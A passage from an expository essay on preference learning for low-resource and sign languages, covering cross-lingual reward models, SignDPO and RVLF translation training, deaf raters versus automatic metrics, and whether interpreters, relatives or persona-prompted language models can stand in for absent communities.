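|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 50–55% | 58–67% |
| Santali | 44–61% | 60–68% |
| Manipuri | 47–59% | 60–68% |
| Odia | 50–63% | 65–78% |

Before a reward model scores an answer in Bodo, RELIC searches related languages with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali, for pairs of good and bad answers and gives them to the model as examples. This helps, but a reward model that is right two times in three still trains a chatbot toward the worse answer a third of the time.

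The difference between Hindi and Bodo probably comes from pretraining. A reward model starts as a language model, and one trained on a lot of Hindi text can apply what it learned from English preferences to Hindi answers. It can't do this in a language it has barely been trained on. Bigger models have usually been trained on more text, so current systems may do better than these results suggest. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judge models on tasks that also required interpreting images. GPT-5 scored nearly as well in Kazakh (80.6 per cent) as in English (81.7 per cent), although some cheaper models did poorly overall.

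Developers can also use borrowed preferences to create new training pairs. Yang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that had learned preferences only from English pairs. It wrote ten answers to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German and French. They scored each answer by how much more likely the English preference training had made it, given the English version of the prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a new preference pair. After two rounds, the model's win rate on a multilingual test had risen by an average of 12.7 per cent.

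GPT-4o, acting as judge, agreed with the new pairs 61 to 69 per cent of the time in the four languages. When the researchers translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement fell to between 46 and 48 per cent. With only 100 pairs per language, that is indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers suspect that translation distorts the answers.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) extended the approach to some smaller European languages. A model wrote 64 answers to each machine-translated prompt, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. The top-scoring answer was treated as preferred, and one that scored well below average, though not necessarily the worst, was treated as rejected. After DPO on these pairs, a nine-billion-parameter European model improved on its starting point in 10 of 14 comparisons on standard tests, by at most 3.6 points,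 and never dropped by more than 1.3 points. In Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, judge models preferred its answers to those it gave before DPO.

No Welsh or Maltese speaker took part in that evaluation. The team checked its judges on M-RewardBench, which includes none of the four smaller languages. The reward model and the main judge also both come from the Qwen family, so they may share preferences that speakers would not. The results are encouraging for Welsh, but the next step is to check them with Welsh speakers.

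### Fluency transfers better than values

Preferences borrowed from other groups work well when speakers of different languages want the same thing. Nearly everyone wants grammatical sentences and correct answers. People differ more on whether a reply should mention religion, how formally it should address an elder, or whether deafness is a problem to fix.

One can treat a group's score for an output as the sum of two parts: quality, which all competent speakers would judge alike, and fit with the group's values. A reward model trained on English preference pairs learns both quality and the English-speaking annotators' values, without separating them. On a test with translated English labels, the model then scores well by reproducing both, even where Czech speakers would have chosen the other answer. The rise from 83.5 to 89 per cent on M-RewardBench probably reflects better understanding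 of the languages, but it could also partly mean that newer models apply English-speaking annotators' values more consistently in Czech.

The translation process makes such differences harder to find. Gureja and colleagues removed some items with concepts specific to English, which is sensible in a translated test but may remove the questions on which speakers would differ most. They found that models departed from their English choices more often in general conversation than in reasoning or safety. They treat these departures as inconsistency, but in some conversations a different choice may suit speakers of the other language better.

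The evidence on fluency and correctness is stronger, partly because some of it comes from speakers of the languages concerned. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used human-corrected machine translations from English into eight languages, and treated the corrected version as preferred and the raw version as rejected. In one pair, the machine had left the word "turncoat" in a German sentence and the translator replaced it with "Verräter", a choice any German speaker would agree with. *CAPO* modified DPO to give more weight to clear preferences, and the resulting model picked the corrected version more often than one trained with ordinary DPO. But a correction is an imperfect record of a preference. In one of the paper's examples, the translator changed nothing, so the preferred and rejected versions are identical.

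A small community with a few translators could produce such data in the course of ordinary work. A model would learn little about values from it, because translators correct the wording of a text after its author has already chosen the content.

Few tests are written originally in the language they assess. For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts from fluent Indonesian speakers and had Indonesian annotators judge five models' answers. The largest mR3 model's judgments match theirs 74 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent on the translated test. The 15-point gap does not by itself show that the English labels missed Indonesian values.

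The details do not support this. The two tests use different questions, and the Indonesian pairs may simply be harder. When Wiyono and colleagues tested 12 models, most scored around 80 per cent on creative writing and open questions, where one would expect cultural differences to matter most. They did worst on translation, scoring 41 to 61 per cent. The annotators rated answers for relevance and fluency before choosing a favourite, which would draw their attention to quality. They came from a narrow section of Indonesian society, as the researchers acknowledge, so even this test could miss many Indonesians' values.

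A direct test would ask community members to choose between two answers that are both fluent and correct but differ in something the community cares about. The five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues comes closest, and it found wide disagreement within each country. Borrowing American preferences for Hindi speakers is therefore doubtful, because both Americans and Indians disagree among themselves. The survey covered no minority language. For many languages with plenty of text, developers can reasonably expect English preferences to improve fluency and correctness, but they have almost no evidence about whether speakers welcome the values that come with those preferences.

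### Can personalisation fill the gap later?

A company could reply that it doesn't need to know a community's preferences in advance, because users can teach the model after release. Gârbacea (2026) makes the general case for learning from individual users in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a model trained on the average gives everybody direct answers. A model that learned from each user's ratings, corrections and edits could satisfy both groups.

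This would solve much of the problem in the earlier example. If 100,000 users chose between the two replies after release, and members of the community used the chatbot as much as anyone else, about 500 of the choices would be theirs, and the standard error would fall below 2 points. The company would still need to know which choices came from the community, or at least keep each user's choices together. Otherwise it would only correct its population estimate by a quarter of a point.

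The available methods mostly help minorities who already supply data. *CoPL* (2025) learns a user's preferences from as few as eight comparisons by drawing on other users' answers. It was tested on 10,000 simulated users, divided evenly into two or four groups with priorities such as helpfulness or honesty. The method would have no similar users to draw on for someone whose priorities matched none of the groups, and the test included nobody like that.

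Other methods aim to protect the group that a model serves worst. MaxMin, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues described in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), infers each group's preferences from the data, then trains a model to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. It can't identify a group absent from the data as the least satisfied, however badly the model serves that group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) offers every named group a guarantee that compares its outcome with the best a fixed policy could achieve for it, but the method needs records of who belongs to which group. The paper also discusses a related method by Latham and Moharrami, which sets a minimum level of welfare for protected groups and learns what they want from comparisons they supply.

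Feedback after release also varies in quality because some users choose carelessly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a way to estimate how attentive each user is. When groups of users behave differently, the method is guaranteed to approach the right answer as the number of users in each group grows without limit, which gives little assurance for a language with a few hundred users.

People also have to be able to use a product before they can correct it. A signer can't give feedback through a camera if the system doesn't recognise their sign language. People who find a product useless tend to stop using it, so later feedback comes disproportionately from those it already serves well. Feedback also comes after the mistake, which may be acceptable for a clumsy email but not for a mistranslated question about a patient's allergies.

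Personalisation is weakest when the user is not the person most affected. Suppose the hearing parents of a deaf baby ask a chatbot whether they should learn to sign. If it has learned that they trust doctors and like reassurance, it may give them a comforting answer about implants and speech, which they may rate highly. The child has far more at stake, and Deaf adults know what it is like to grow up without a sign language, but neither takes part in the conversation or gives feedback.

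Gârbacea recognises that personalisation can trap people in filter bubbles or help a system manipulate them, and would keep it within safety limits that apply to every user. One limit could require the chatbot to tell such parents about the risk of language deprivation, even if they would rather not hear about it. Somebody has to decide whether to include that rule, and Deaf people can't take part in that decision by rating the chatbot's replies.

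## Preference training for sign language without signers' preferences

Developers can run preference training without asking anyone for a preference. In *SignDPO*, Pu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to improve a system that translates Chinese and American sign languages into text. No one, signer or non-signer, compared translations for it. The preferred items came from existing datasets, and software produced every rejected one.

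### How SignDPO makes its pairs

SignDPO reduces a signer to the coordinates of 69 points: 21 on each hand, 18 on the face and nine on the upper body. It starts with a translation model already trained on a large collection of signing. The usual next step is to train the model to imitate reference translations, the sentences that a dataset pairs with its clips. Pu and colleagues criticise this step because imitation never penalises a fluent but wrong sentence, and because the model can do fairly well by guessing what people usually say instead of following the signing.

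Their remedy is to damage the signing. A program may swap in a different clip, blank every point, blank scattered frames or blank one hand. It may also play the clip backwards or shuffle its frames. It damages one copy throughout and another only around the frame to which the model pays most attention. For the blanked and swapped clips, training increases this quantity:

$$u = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y\mid X)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(Y\mid X^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y\mid X^-)}$$

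Here $X$ is the true signing, $X^-$ the damaged copy and $Y$ the reference translation. The other symbols are those of the DPO loss. This pair has two inputs for the same output, unlike an ordinary preference pair. The model learns to assign the reference a lower probability when the signing no longer supports it.

SignDPO also uses flawed translations. Pu and colleagues collected imperfect translations from their starting model and scored them by formula for completeness, faithfulness and fluency. They then fine-tuned a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write a translation with any given set of scores. During preference training, GPT-4.1-nano receives a reference translation and three scores, and the flawed version it writes becomes the rejected item in a preference pair. The pairs' closest link to human judgment is COMET, a quality measure based on people's ratings of translations. COMET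 makes up a tenth of the fluency score, and the program skips it if it fails to load.

The choice of what to damage reflects a view of what matters in signing. The program can blank a hand, but it has no setting to blank only the face, even though the face plays a role in grammar. It picks the right hand three-quarters of the time, regardless of which hand the signer favours. Training also makes the correct translation less likely when a hand is missing, which could make the system worse for people who sign with one hand. This is speculation, but a signer on the team might have thought to test for this.

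### Benchmark scores and the origin of the references

BLEU-4, the field's usual score, measures how many of an output's words, and runs of up to four words, also appear in the reference. An output identical to the reference scores 100. The table compares SignDPO with the best earlier systems that do not use glosses. Some of the earlier scores come from *RVLF* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

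| Benchmark | Sign language | SignDPO | Best earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSL-Daily | Chinese | 28.36 | about 26.7 |
| OpenASL | American | 24.35 | 23.14 |
| How2Sign | American | 15.58 | 15.50 |

Pu and colleagues report that SignDPO leads by more than five points on How2Sign, but they compare it with a system that scored 9.70. Their own table includes an earlier system that scored 12.40, and Hu and colleagues list two more that scored 14.90 and 15.50. SignDPO leads the best of these by less than a tenth of a point.

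SignDPO does help. On CSL-Daily, ten rounds of ordinary imitation brought the starting model to 21.81. DPO with only the flawed translations reached 25.10, and DPO with only the damaged signing reached 27.95. The flawed translations, the part of SignDPO most like ordinary preference learning, therefore contributed least. GPT-4.1-nano learned to write those flaws from sentences in the test sets, which developers should keep out of training. Because the flawed translations contributed so little, this mistake can explain at most about 0.4 points of the final CSL-Daily score.

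*How2Sign* (Duarte, Palaskar and colleagues, 2020) describes 11 signers, of whom five were hearing, four Deaf and two hard of hearing. Four of the hearing signers were professional interpreters, so part of the collection is interpreted data. The signers watched English instructional videos with subtitles, slowed to three-quarters speed, and translated them into ASL as they watched. The subtitles, which the videos' uploaders had supplied before any signing took place, became the reference translations. A system tested on How2Sign therefore has to recover the original English from an ASL translation of it, and loses points if it translates the signing faithfully but in different words.

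Much less is clear about the other two benchmarks. Rao and colleagues describe CSL-Daily as laboratory recordings about daily life and OpenASL as a collection of online videos on various topics. Pu and colleagues list each dataset's language, number of clips and size in gigabytes, but not who signed or who wrote the sentences. These sentences define what SignDPO is trained to prefer, so the people who wrote them are its closest equivalent to annotators.

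### Rewarding closeness to a reference

RVLF dispenses with rejected items. The model writes several translations of the same clip, and a program gives each one a reward:

$$r = \lambda \cdot \text{BLEU-4} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{ROUGE-L}$$

ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, even with other words in between. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two measures. Training makes translations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An annotator or a reward model would normally supply these rewards, but here they come from comparing each translation with the reference sentence.

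This stage raised RVLF's BLEU-4 on CSL-Daily by 2.4 points. Rao and colleagues consider it an advantage that training now matches the evaluation measures. But training a model to score well on BLEU should raise its BLEU score, so the gain is weak evidence of better translation. Hu and colleagues used a similar reward and also reported BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning that was not part of the reward. BLEURT rose from 49.55 to 50.01 with the standard version of the method, so the improvement extends slightly beyond the rewarded measures, although BLEURT relies on the same reference translations.

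*Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports a more basic problem, which is that BLEU-4 scores stayed substantial even when the researchers badly corrupted the signing. Signed sentences often have no counterpart to English words such as "the" or "for", so a language model raises its score by supplying them from its knowledge of English. RVLF's reward encourages this guessing. SignDPO's damaged clips discourage it, which is an advantage, but BLEU is a poor measure of how well they work.

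### Does a translation have a right answer?

One view is that this training doesn't need signers' preferences, because translation has right and wrong answers. If a signer says she missed the train, "I caught the train" is a worse translation whatever anyone prefers. On this view, "preference" is only the name of a training method. Most of the errors that Pu and colleagues display support it. Any competent reader would reject the output that moved snow from tomorrow to the day after, and the one that read "the business happens because it is about a certification program".

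But Pu and colleagues also say that the method aligns translations with "human-preferred linguistic patterns", and they judge the tone of translations in their appendix. They fault one output for "I will show you", which they find more authoritative than the reference's "we're going to be learning". They call "you should" blunt compared with "I would advise". Both references are subtitles from How2Sign, so they are judging tone by how the presenter of an English video spoke, without considering whether the ASL signer was equally tentative.

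The other view is that a reference written in a spoken language leaves out much of what signers care about. *Perspectives on Capturing Emotional Expressiveness in Sign Language* (2025) reports interviews with eight deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing signers in Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United States. The signers described emotion in the speed and size of signing as well as in the face and body, all of which a subtitle may omit.

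Suppose a Deaf tenant signs a message to a landlord in a neutral manner. It says that this is the third report about the heating and asks for somebody to come today. A system offers two translations:

- A: "I have now reported the heating three times. Please send someone today."
- B: "Sorry to trouble you about the heating a third time. Could someone come today?"

Translations A and B give the landlord the same facts, but A makes the tenant sound firm and B makes them sound apologetic. If the dataset's translator wrote "This is the third time I have reported the heating. Please send someone today", A scores 69 out of 100 on ROUGE-L and B scores 36. If the translator wrote "Sorry to bother you a third time about the heating. Could someone come today?", A scores 31 and B scores 71. Training on these scores would make the system firmer or more apologetic depending on the translator's habits.

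Tone is part of meaning, so a better reference is the remedy when the signing settles the tone. If the tenant had signed with obvious anger, for example, B would be a mistranslation. In this example the signing doesn't settle the tone, but the translator still has to choose one in English. Adding the second sentence as another reference would mean that neither answer lost points, but it wouldn't determine which one to send. The tenant could decide, and two tenants might well disagree. A tenant who reads little English has the most to lose, because they cannot see how the message makes them sound. To ask that tenant which they prefer, developers would have to explain the difference in ASL.

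References also don't show which errors matter most. If the reference is "Do not take this medicine with milk", the dangerous translation "Do take this medicine with milk" scores 92 on ROUGE-L, while the correct "Avoid milk when you take this medicine" scores 43. This is mainly a fault of the measure, and a better one could fix it without a survey of signers. But ranking less obvious errors, such as misspelling a Deaf person's name or getting an appointment time slightly wrong, requires knowing how they affect people. SignDPO's training does not distinguish between serious and trivial flaws in the rejected translations.

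A system can therefore learn from a good reference that the train left without the signer, but not how signers want to come across, because nobody recorded their preferences.

### Where deaf raters disagree with automatic scores

Researchers do ask deaf people to rate finished systems, usually ones that generate signing. For *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers* (2025), Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues at Apple and several universities recruited 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people whose main language was ASL. Participants watched signed videos and wrote in English what they understood. They then saw the intended English sentence and rated the video's meaning, grammar and style, and facial expressions. They rated the meaning of the full system's videos at least acceptable 54 per cent of the time.

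The system first turns English into glosses, which scored 27.6 on BLEU-4 against glosses written by human annotators. The researchers animated both sets of glosses with the same software, and participants rated the videos made from the system's glosses as closer in meaning to the English. The system had therefore lost BLEU points for departing from glosses that signers rated lower. The researchers suspect that some annotators had glossed sentences from longer stories, which made little sense on their own.

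Using the English text, the software found 97 per cent of the places where ASL grammar calls for a facial marker, but participants found the facial expressions acceptable less than half the time. Turning the expressions off made no statistically significant difference to any rating. The paper's figures for grammar and style contradict each other: 65 per cent of ratings were at least acceptable according to the results section, but close to half were poor or very poor according to the discussion. Most participants also rated their own English as good or excellent, so the study provides little evidence about signers who struggle with English.

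In *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with automatic scores more systematically. They paid 13 native deaf signers of three sign languages used in Switzerland to rate generated signing from 0 to 100, and gave the instructions in those languages. The material came from a shared task, a competition in which research teams test systems on the same data. Human signing averaged 77, while three automatic systems averaged 30, 22 and 5.

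The system that averaged 5 did best on a common measure of the distance between its body points and those of a human signer. Across all the systems, that measure had a correlation of −0.41 with the raters' scores, so systems that did better on it tended to be rated lower. Another common method translates the generated signing back into text and calculates BLEU-4, which had a correlation of only 0.21 with the raters' scores. Jiang and colleagues then tuned a distance measure that uses only the hands, and its correlation was 0.76. Deaf raters' scores had a correlation of 0.77 with one another, so the measure seems almost as good as a human rater.

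That holds for telling a good system from a bad one, but among the outputs of a single system, the tuned measure's correlation with the raters was between 0.04 and 0.26. Raters also agreed less with one another on these outputs, at 0.22 to 0.52, but still more than they agreed with the measure. Preference learning commonly compares several outputs of the same model, which is where this measure is weakest.

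Feedback from the raters also led the researchers to change one of the systems. It fingerspelled every word for which it had no sign, and the raters found this tedious. The researchers made it skip those words, and its average rating rose from 22 to 30 even though it now left things out. The comparison is rough because the raters judged more outputs from the second version. Still, they showed a preference for an incomplete message over a complete one that was tiring to watch. The researchers learned of this preference because the raters could comment as well as score.

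There is less evidence that automatic scores match human judgment for translation from signing into text, which is what SignDPO and RVLF do. Shared tasks in 2022 and 2023 included careful human ratings, but Jiang and colleagues note that nobody had reported how well automatic scores match them. RVLF therefore trains on a measure with no published evidence that it reflects what people think of sign translations. *Beyond BLEU* proposes a replacement that tests whether a translation lets someone answer questions about the content. The researchers first checked it against human judgment on spoken-language benchmarks, which does not show that signers would agree with it.

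Many studies are vague about who did the rating. *Neural Sign Actors* (2023) calls evaluation by hard-of-hearing people the most critical benchmark, but describes its 15 raters only as fluent in ASL. *Signs as Tokens* (2024) used nine "professional" signers of American or Chinese Sign Language, a description that could also fit hearing interpreters. The choice of raters can affect the results. In *Empowering Sign Language Communication* (2024), 34 people identified the emotion in faces generated by two methods. Signers did better than non-signers with one method's faces and worse with the other's. Only five of the 34 signed, so this is weak evidence at most, but pooling the answers would have hidden the difference.

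Collecting real preferences for training looks feasible. *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (2026) is not about sign language, but it shows how this can be done. A model produced four facial reactions to each speaker, annotators rated them for qualities such as empathy and naturalness, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairs for DPO. Sign language researchers already gather similar judgments. For *SeRV* (2026), five unpaid ASL signers chose the best of three avatars for each of 20 sentences. *Toward LLM-Mediated Sign Language Interaction* (2026) describes an ASL system that shares the name SignGPT with the British project. For that study, 12 Deaf people spent a month rating pairs of signed replies without knowing which system had made them.

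Those 12 people, all aged 20 to 30, assessed 250 pairs each, or 3,000 in total. They are too few and too narrow a group to represent ASL signers, but their ratings are enough to begin checking whether signers' preferences match those derived from a reference sentence. The researchers used the ratings only to evaluate their system.

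## Substitutes for the judgments of absent people

A substitute is a person or model whose judgments a developer uses in place of an absent community's. Few developers can get 12 Deaf people to rate signed replies for a month, so they may instead use an interpreter on contract, an engineer with a deaf sister, a linguist at a nearby university, signers of a different sign language, or a language model told to answer as a Deaf person would.

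### Interpreters, relatives, linguists and related groups

An interpreter works in both languages every day and may have met signers of more ages and backgrounds than many Deaf people have. An interpreter will notice if a translation gets the time of an appointment wrong. But interpreters mostly see Deaf people while a hearing person is in the room, so they learn less about how Deaf friends sign to each other. An interpreter who fears losing work to an avatar may also find faults in it that signers would overlook, and one paid by the developer may be too lenient.

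Hearing parents often know one deaf person extremely well, including what that person finds tiring or embarrassing. Few of them sign fluently, though, and what they want for a child may not be what the child will want at 30. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives the example of autism, where the medical treatment that relatives and carers may advocate has taken priority over autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma. A parent who hopes that a deaf child will speak might likewise rate a speech-training app more highly than deaf adults do.

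A hearing linguist who signs knows the grammar but may not know what signers enjoy watching. The Deaf raters in Switzerland found it tedious when a system fingerspelled every unknown word, but a linguist checking for completeness could easily have chosen that system.

Members of a related group share some of the community's circumstances. A British signer cannot judge ASL grammar but knows what it is like to depend on an interpreter at the doctor's. But people in similar circumstances may still have different preferences. Most German dialect speakers opposed spellcheckers, which speakers of some other minority languages wanted, so a developer who asked one group about the other could have built the wrong tool.

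Developers can avoid some of these errors by asking each substitute only about what that person is well placed to know. They can also have a few community members judge a sample of the same items. Without that comparison, developers can't tell how much the substitute's judgments differ from the community's.

### Who rates ableism as disabled people do?

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, made such a comparison for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. It is unusually informative because it included human and machine substitutes. The researchers collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 of them as ableist. In the United States, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments, from 1 to 10, for ableism and for toxicity (roughly, how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion). Four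 language models rated all 200 comments in 20 separate trials. These are the average ratings for the ableist comments:

| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |

On toxicity, three of the four models came closer to the disabled people's average than non-disabled people did. This suggests that a human substitute is not always better than a machine.

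Matching an average is a weak test of a substitute, though. A program that gave every comment a 7 would nearly match the disabled raters' average, but it would be useless for moderation or preference learning, which both depend on which items a judge ranks as worse. Gemini's average was the furthest from the disabled raters', but its ranking of the ableist comments by toxicity was the closest to theirs, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4. Noise probably explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, because on average no more than six or seven disabled people rated each comment.

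The largest errors were on remarks that sound kind. Disabled people rated the toxicity of a comment praising someone's fashion sense "even though you can't see" at 8.4, while Gemini rated it 2.6. Disabled people gave 9.67 to a comment that called autism a gift that makes people smart, and GPT-4 gave it 3.8. Claude and Llama overrated the ableism of a comment objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism, giving it 6.6 and 6.0, while disabled people gave it 1.33. A platform that relied on either model might therefore hide a complaint about abuse.

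Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations. Many found them generic, cold or judgmental. When someone commented that they prayed for God to take away a person's wheelchair forever, Gemini described the comment as "extremely malicious". One participant thought people who write such things may not realise that an injury or illness can make a wheelchair permanently necessary. A developer who collects only scores would miss cases where two judges agree that a comment is offensive but want different responses to it.

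Of the study's disabled participants, 15 per cent were deaf or hard of hearing, while 58 per cent reported psychological conditions. Phutane and colleagues do not mention matching raters to comments about their own disability, so some disabled raters may also have been substitutes for the people a comment was about, for example if someone with dyslexia rated a remark about deaf people.

### Language models told to answer as a member

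A developer can also tell a model to answer as a member of the absent group. Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 people and 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers told four models to answer from the group's perspective, then measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' answers or the outsiders' imitations.

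For people with impaired vision, the models mostly resembled the outsiders. Their answers about what it is like to be such a person in American society were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity). The same was true in 27 of 48 comparisons on political questions. One of GPT-4's answers about immigration focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imagining blindness might start there, but a blind person is more likely to discuss immigration itself.

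Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text. Web pages seldom record who wrote them, so a model learns what "a blind person" thinks largely from text that mentions blind people, much of it written by sighted people. Names carry more information about the author. When the researchers replaced "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black men. Deaf people seldom have names that identify them as deaf, so this technique would help them little.

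The models' answers were also too similar. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five positions the researchers distinguished. Raising the setting that controls randomness made its answers more varied, but they became gibberish before they matched the range of human opinion. A developer who asked such a model about interpreters 100 times might keep getting the position of the main Deaf organisations without ever getting the view of a deaf person who is tired of interpreters.

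The category "impaired vision" weakens the comparison because it included colour-blind people, whose lives may be quite unlike what outsiders picture when they hear the phrase. The four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect newer models to share these faults as long as developers train them to predict web text without knowing who wrote it, but they did not test today's models. They tried labelling tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic, only with race and gender. Telling the models to take on an identity made little difference in those tasks, which may be reassuring for preference learning, but the result can't be extended to disability.

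Other researchers have found that models reproduce the average results of human studies fairly well, usually with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated participants may be useful in pilot studies. For example, a developer could use them to find confusing questions in a survey before sending it to signers, as long as the signers still answer it.

### Model judges trained on speakers' judgments

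Models that judge chatbot replies improve when they learn from people who belong to the group. For *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), 1,934 annotators judged 6,423 pairs of chatbot replies in 47 language varieties. All the annotators were native speakers from the relevant region. Brazilians, for example, judged Brazilian Portuguese. The prompts asked about topics such as helping a host family prepare for a local holiday or politely requesting a second helping. Annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, fit with local culture or local accuracy, depending on the prompt. Their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

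Eight models then graded a held-out set of these replies, and none matched the human annotators. The best, GPT-4.1, correctly identified the better reply or a tie 59 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. When it saw the replies one at a time instead of in pairs, its accuracy fell to 42 per cent.

Training on the speakers' judgments closed most of that gap. A version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached agreement comparable to that of human annotators. The training data included only about 100 pairs per variety, which a small community could produce. But the 47 varieties all belong to widely used languages, and the model could learn from all of them at once, so the result may not extend to a language it has barely been trained on.

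Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a smaller judge and used its grades to improve a chatbot. Human raters confirmed that the chatbot got better, but model evaluators overestimated the gain by 0.6. Developers who relied only on models would have thought the chatbot had improved more than it had.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, investigated whether a model that has learned one population's preferences can still recognise another's. They studied activations, the internal numbers a model produces when it reads a reply, in small open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They compared the average activations for replies that annotators had preferred with those for replies they had rejected. The two averages already differed in models that had only been pretrained. On standard preference datasets, later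 training to follow instructions and preferences widened the distance by up to 40 per cent.

The opposite happened with PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by annotators' location and age, and found that the same later training shrank or removed the distance. They conclude that models aligned to one set of preferences are unfit to judge on behalf of people with different preferences.

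That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A distance between averages measures how visible a difference is inside the model, not whether the model could use it to choose correctly. The researchers tested models as judges on three standard datasets, but not on PRISM. PRISM is also almost entirely in English, so it covers cultural differences better than linguistic ones. The finding is still a good reason to test a judge on the intended population before trusting it.

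Galatolo and Beloucif also propose a method that needs far fewer human labels. People from the target population judge up to 500 pairs of replies, and a simple classifier is trained on the model's activations to distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones. The classifier then labels 50,000 more pairs for preference training. On a standard dataset, this method beat training directly on the 500 pairs for four of five models, and it performed about as well as training on 1,000 to 2,500 human labels.

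Five signers could supply 500 labels by judging 100 pairs each. A classifier trained on those labels would then apply their opinions, including any peculiar ones, to 50,000 pairs. It would probably also fail on matters that the original 500 pairs didn't cover. The method lets a few participants accomplish more, but it still requires them to take part.

### Alcoff on speaking for others

People also object to substitutes for reasons other than inaccuracy. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. Some feminists at the time thought it was not. Joyce Trebilcot, for instance, renounced trying to get other women to accept her beliefs in place of their own.

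Alcoff shared the worry about speaking for others but did not want to ban it. The meaning of words depends on the speaker's position, so a hearing executive and a Deaf teacher who both call a signing avatar "good enough" are making different claims. Alcoff proposed that people who speak for others examine their motives, how their position affects what they say, whether they are answerable to the people they speak for, and what effect their words will have.

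The biggest problem with substitutes is answerability. If an interpreter privately advises a company that Deaf people will accept an avatar, Deaf people can't correct that advice unless they learn of it. A model that answers as a Deaf person has the same problem, and it also has no reputation in the community to lose. The company itself would have to answer for the model's judgments, for instance by publishing them so that Deaf people could dispute them.

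Keeping quiet is not always better. *Intersectional Epistemologies* describes Nora Berenstain's criticism of people in dominant positions who decline to discuss an injustice because they have not suffered it. Berenstain, who was writing about prejudice against trans women, argues that people who do this confuse not being a target with having no place in the power structure. A hearing engineer could make the same mistake by staying silent when their team plans to train a sign language model entirely on television interpreters. The engineer can't speak for Deaf people but can still object, and silence would leave the choice to colleagues who are also hearing.

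Hiring a member of the community also doesn't settle who speaks for it. In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) examines unelected representatives of groups, from Martin Luther King to a neighbour at a school board meeting. People often argue for choosing members as representatives because members know more. Salkin grants that experience can make some things easier to know but, according to Stanford, objects that people who argue this may be assuming that all members share one essential identity. Choosing representatives this way can also burden members with all the explaining.

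Salkin holds that an audience can make someone an informal representative simply by treating them as one. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, reply that this gives audiences too much power, since officials could get a group's "consent" by talking only to members who are willing to give it. They set three conditions for speaking for a group: the group must authorise the speaker, the speaker must intend to speak for it, and the audience must recognise both.

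Organisers of a forest programme in Nigeria invited villagers they considered typical, then treated those villagers' views as the views of their communities. In Australia, an Aboriginal civil servant referred to as Jay kept telling colleagues to ask Aboriginal people themselves. His colleagues still took his opinions as the Aboriginal view, and he eventually responded with a "blank face". The only Deaf employee on a language technology team could easily end up in Jay's position. The team would then lose that employee's opinion without learning the community's.

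### A model that is never wrong

Suppose a future model can perfectly predict the answer each Deaf person would give to any question, either immediately or after a month of reflection and argument with friends. A company never contacts any Deaf people, but it consults the model on every preference pair and every larger decision, and always does what most Deaf people would favour. For example, it doesn't sell a translator to hospitals if most would oppose the sale.

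One view is that deaf people lose nothing by this method, because they get exactly the products they would have had if the company had asked all of them. The model is also more inclusive than any real consultation. The worldwide survey by Atwell and colleagues received 42 answers, whereas the model covers even a deaf farmer who reads little and has never met a researcher. Anyone who insists on a meeting has to explain why it would serve the farmer better when the farmer cannot attend. A milder case is ordering for a friend who is late to a restaurant. If you order the dish they would have chosen, they have little to complain about.

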